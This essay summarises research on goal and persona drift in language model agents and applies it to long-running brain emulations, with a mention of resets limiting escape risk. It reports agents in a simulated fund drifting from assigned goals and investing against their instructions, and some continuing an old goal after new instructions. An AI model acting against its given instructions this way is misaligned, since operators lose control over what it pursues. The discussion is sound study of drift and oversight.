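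In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund with one goal, such as maximizing profit, then showed them news and emails favoring another, such as cutting emissions. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, models told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under ordinary instructions. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably. The best model kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but all four showed some drift.

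A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, and nearly all of them kept to the goal for the full 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from an older one that had already drifted. Several continued the drift and invested against their instructions. Of those tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

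This result matters for rollouts because the model always continues from its own past output. If that output has begun to drift, a model that continues the pattern in its context will carry the drift forward. In another test, Menon and colleagues used the same model throughout each run. They changed the instructions to favor low emissions after the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, and two models kept pursuing profit.

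Ding and colleagues used their copying method on real programming sessions, the longest with 9,643 steps. They asked the models 25 fixed questions, such as which programming language they like best. In a fresh chat, models tend to deny having preferences, but deep into a session some answered Python. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after a programming session than after an equally long stretch of meaningless text.

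The drop was often present at the first checkpoint and did not grow steadily afterward. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the particular history mattered little. One short exchange restating the assistant's role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. The drop was a response to the kind of text in the context window, unlike the slow buildup of error that threatens a year-long rollout.

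Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found something similar inside three open models. They identified a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model is behaving like its usual assistant self. Models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and conversations about the nature of AI. The user's latest message largely predicted where a model was along this direction, but hardly predicted how far it had moved since its previous reply.

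One remedy is to limit how far activity can move along the direction. In tests, this cut harmful responses to prompts designed to change the model's character by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. If someone found a direction for patience, for example, a modeler could limit a simulated person's activity in the same way. But the limit would also prevent the person from becoming more patient for good reasons.

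Developers often summarize a long-running agent's history to shorten it, which can cause slow drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can change the strength of a stored preference. For example, "usually avoids meat" could become "avoids meat" and then "vegetarian". Each summary is so close to the one before that no step looks like a mistake.

These experiments are limited evidence about simulated people. Most measure how a model departs from an instruction or from a manner its developers trained into it, and a preference for Python is very different from a person's sense of right and wrong. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments can't show what happens when synapses and hormones change for a year. The models are also older than the best ones of late 2026, and Menon and colleagues' results suggest that resistance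 to outright pressure improves quickly. The experiments do show that a model's behavior can change even when its parameters don't, because its own output becomes part of its input.

### How much drift would matter

*Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* is optimistic about copying people, arguing that a copy's values would be only as bad as those of the person copied and that developers could choose whom to copy. It acknowledges that the copy might act badly in situations its training didn't cover, but argues that the risk is small because few wrong accounts of how the person thinks would fit a rich recording. This argument is about the moment of copying, while the dispute among people who write about emulation is mostly about what happens afterward.

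Some people expect a copy made once to drift from the original person unless it keeps studying them. A free rollout takes in no new data from the person, and the copy begins a separate life at once. If it runs faster than the person, it also accumulates experience faster. A copy that starts out devoted to the original's interests could end up only sympathetic to them.

Regularly studying the original person would help only while that person is alive, and resetting the copy to their recorded brain activity would overwrite whatever the copy had lived through. Instead, the original could respond to a fixed set of choices, and the modeler could adjust the copy until its answers matched. But if the copy had become more patient after a year of caring for a simulated friend, this adjustment would undo a change that the original might also have gone through in the same position.

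Others reply that a change in values is not a failure, because people endorse many of the changes in their own. Few 40-year-olds want back the opinions they held at 20, and it seems unfair to expect a copy's values to change less than the original person's. But people judge their present values by those same values. A simulated person whose values had drifted through numerical error would probably approve of them too, so this approval is very weak evidence that the change was acceptable.

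Asking the earlier self would be more informative, and a simulation makes this possible. A modeler who saved the state at the start could restart it, describe the later choices and the experiences behind them, and ask whether it accepts those choices. The earlier self might accept a change that came from a friend's illness, but should reject one with no cause in the simulated life. Its answer could still depend on the wording of the question, and few people could foresee how they would feel after decades of unfamiliar experience.

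On a stricter view, a model counts as an emulation only if it stays accurate over long timescales. Matching someone for thirty seconds requires modeling little more than the fast electrical behavior of neurons. But a person also learns, forms new concepts and reconsiders, and a model that can't do these things lacks much of what makes a mind useful or makes it that person's. Developers may be tempted to fill the gap with machine-learned rules chosen because they work well. The resulting model could seem human for half a minute but become less so over months as it learned in ways no human does.

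This is probably the right standard for calling something a copy of a person, but it is hard to apply, since checking it over ten years takes a ten-year recording. It is also stricter than many uses require. Frozen language models that keep notes already do a day's skilled work, so a system can be useful without being able to learn.

That leaves the modest proposal, a short-lived copy that the operator often resets to its starting state. If a random error of 0.01 standard deviations builds up in an hour, resetting every hour keeps it at 0.01, whereas it would reach 0.94 over a year without resets. Resets also make escapes less of a threat, because a model that would almost certainly fail within a year can still be likely to last an hour. Some uses need much less than an hour. A copy running twenty seconds ahead of a living person could warn them that they are about to regret a line of reasoning,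 and they would soon find out whether the warning was right.

Frequent resets also have drawbacks. Any error in the starting state returns with every restart, so a model reset every hour would repeat the same misjudgment 8,760 times a year. A copy that forgets everything each hour can't carry out a long project unless it leaves notes for its successors, and notes can pass on drift just as summaries and inherited transcripts do for language models. To limit this, an operator could have people review the notes, or give each new copy only the original instructions and the finished work.

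The person also changes. The medical students' personality scores correlated at only 0.56 with their scores six years earlier, so a copy restarted from a state saved that long ago might represent its original less well than it did at first, even if the copy had not drifted. Refitting the copy to new recordings would update it, as long as the person was alive to provide them.
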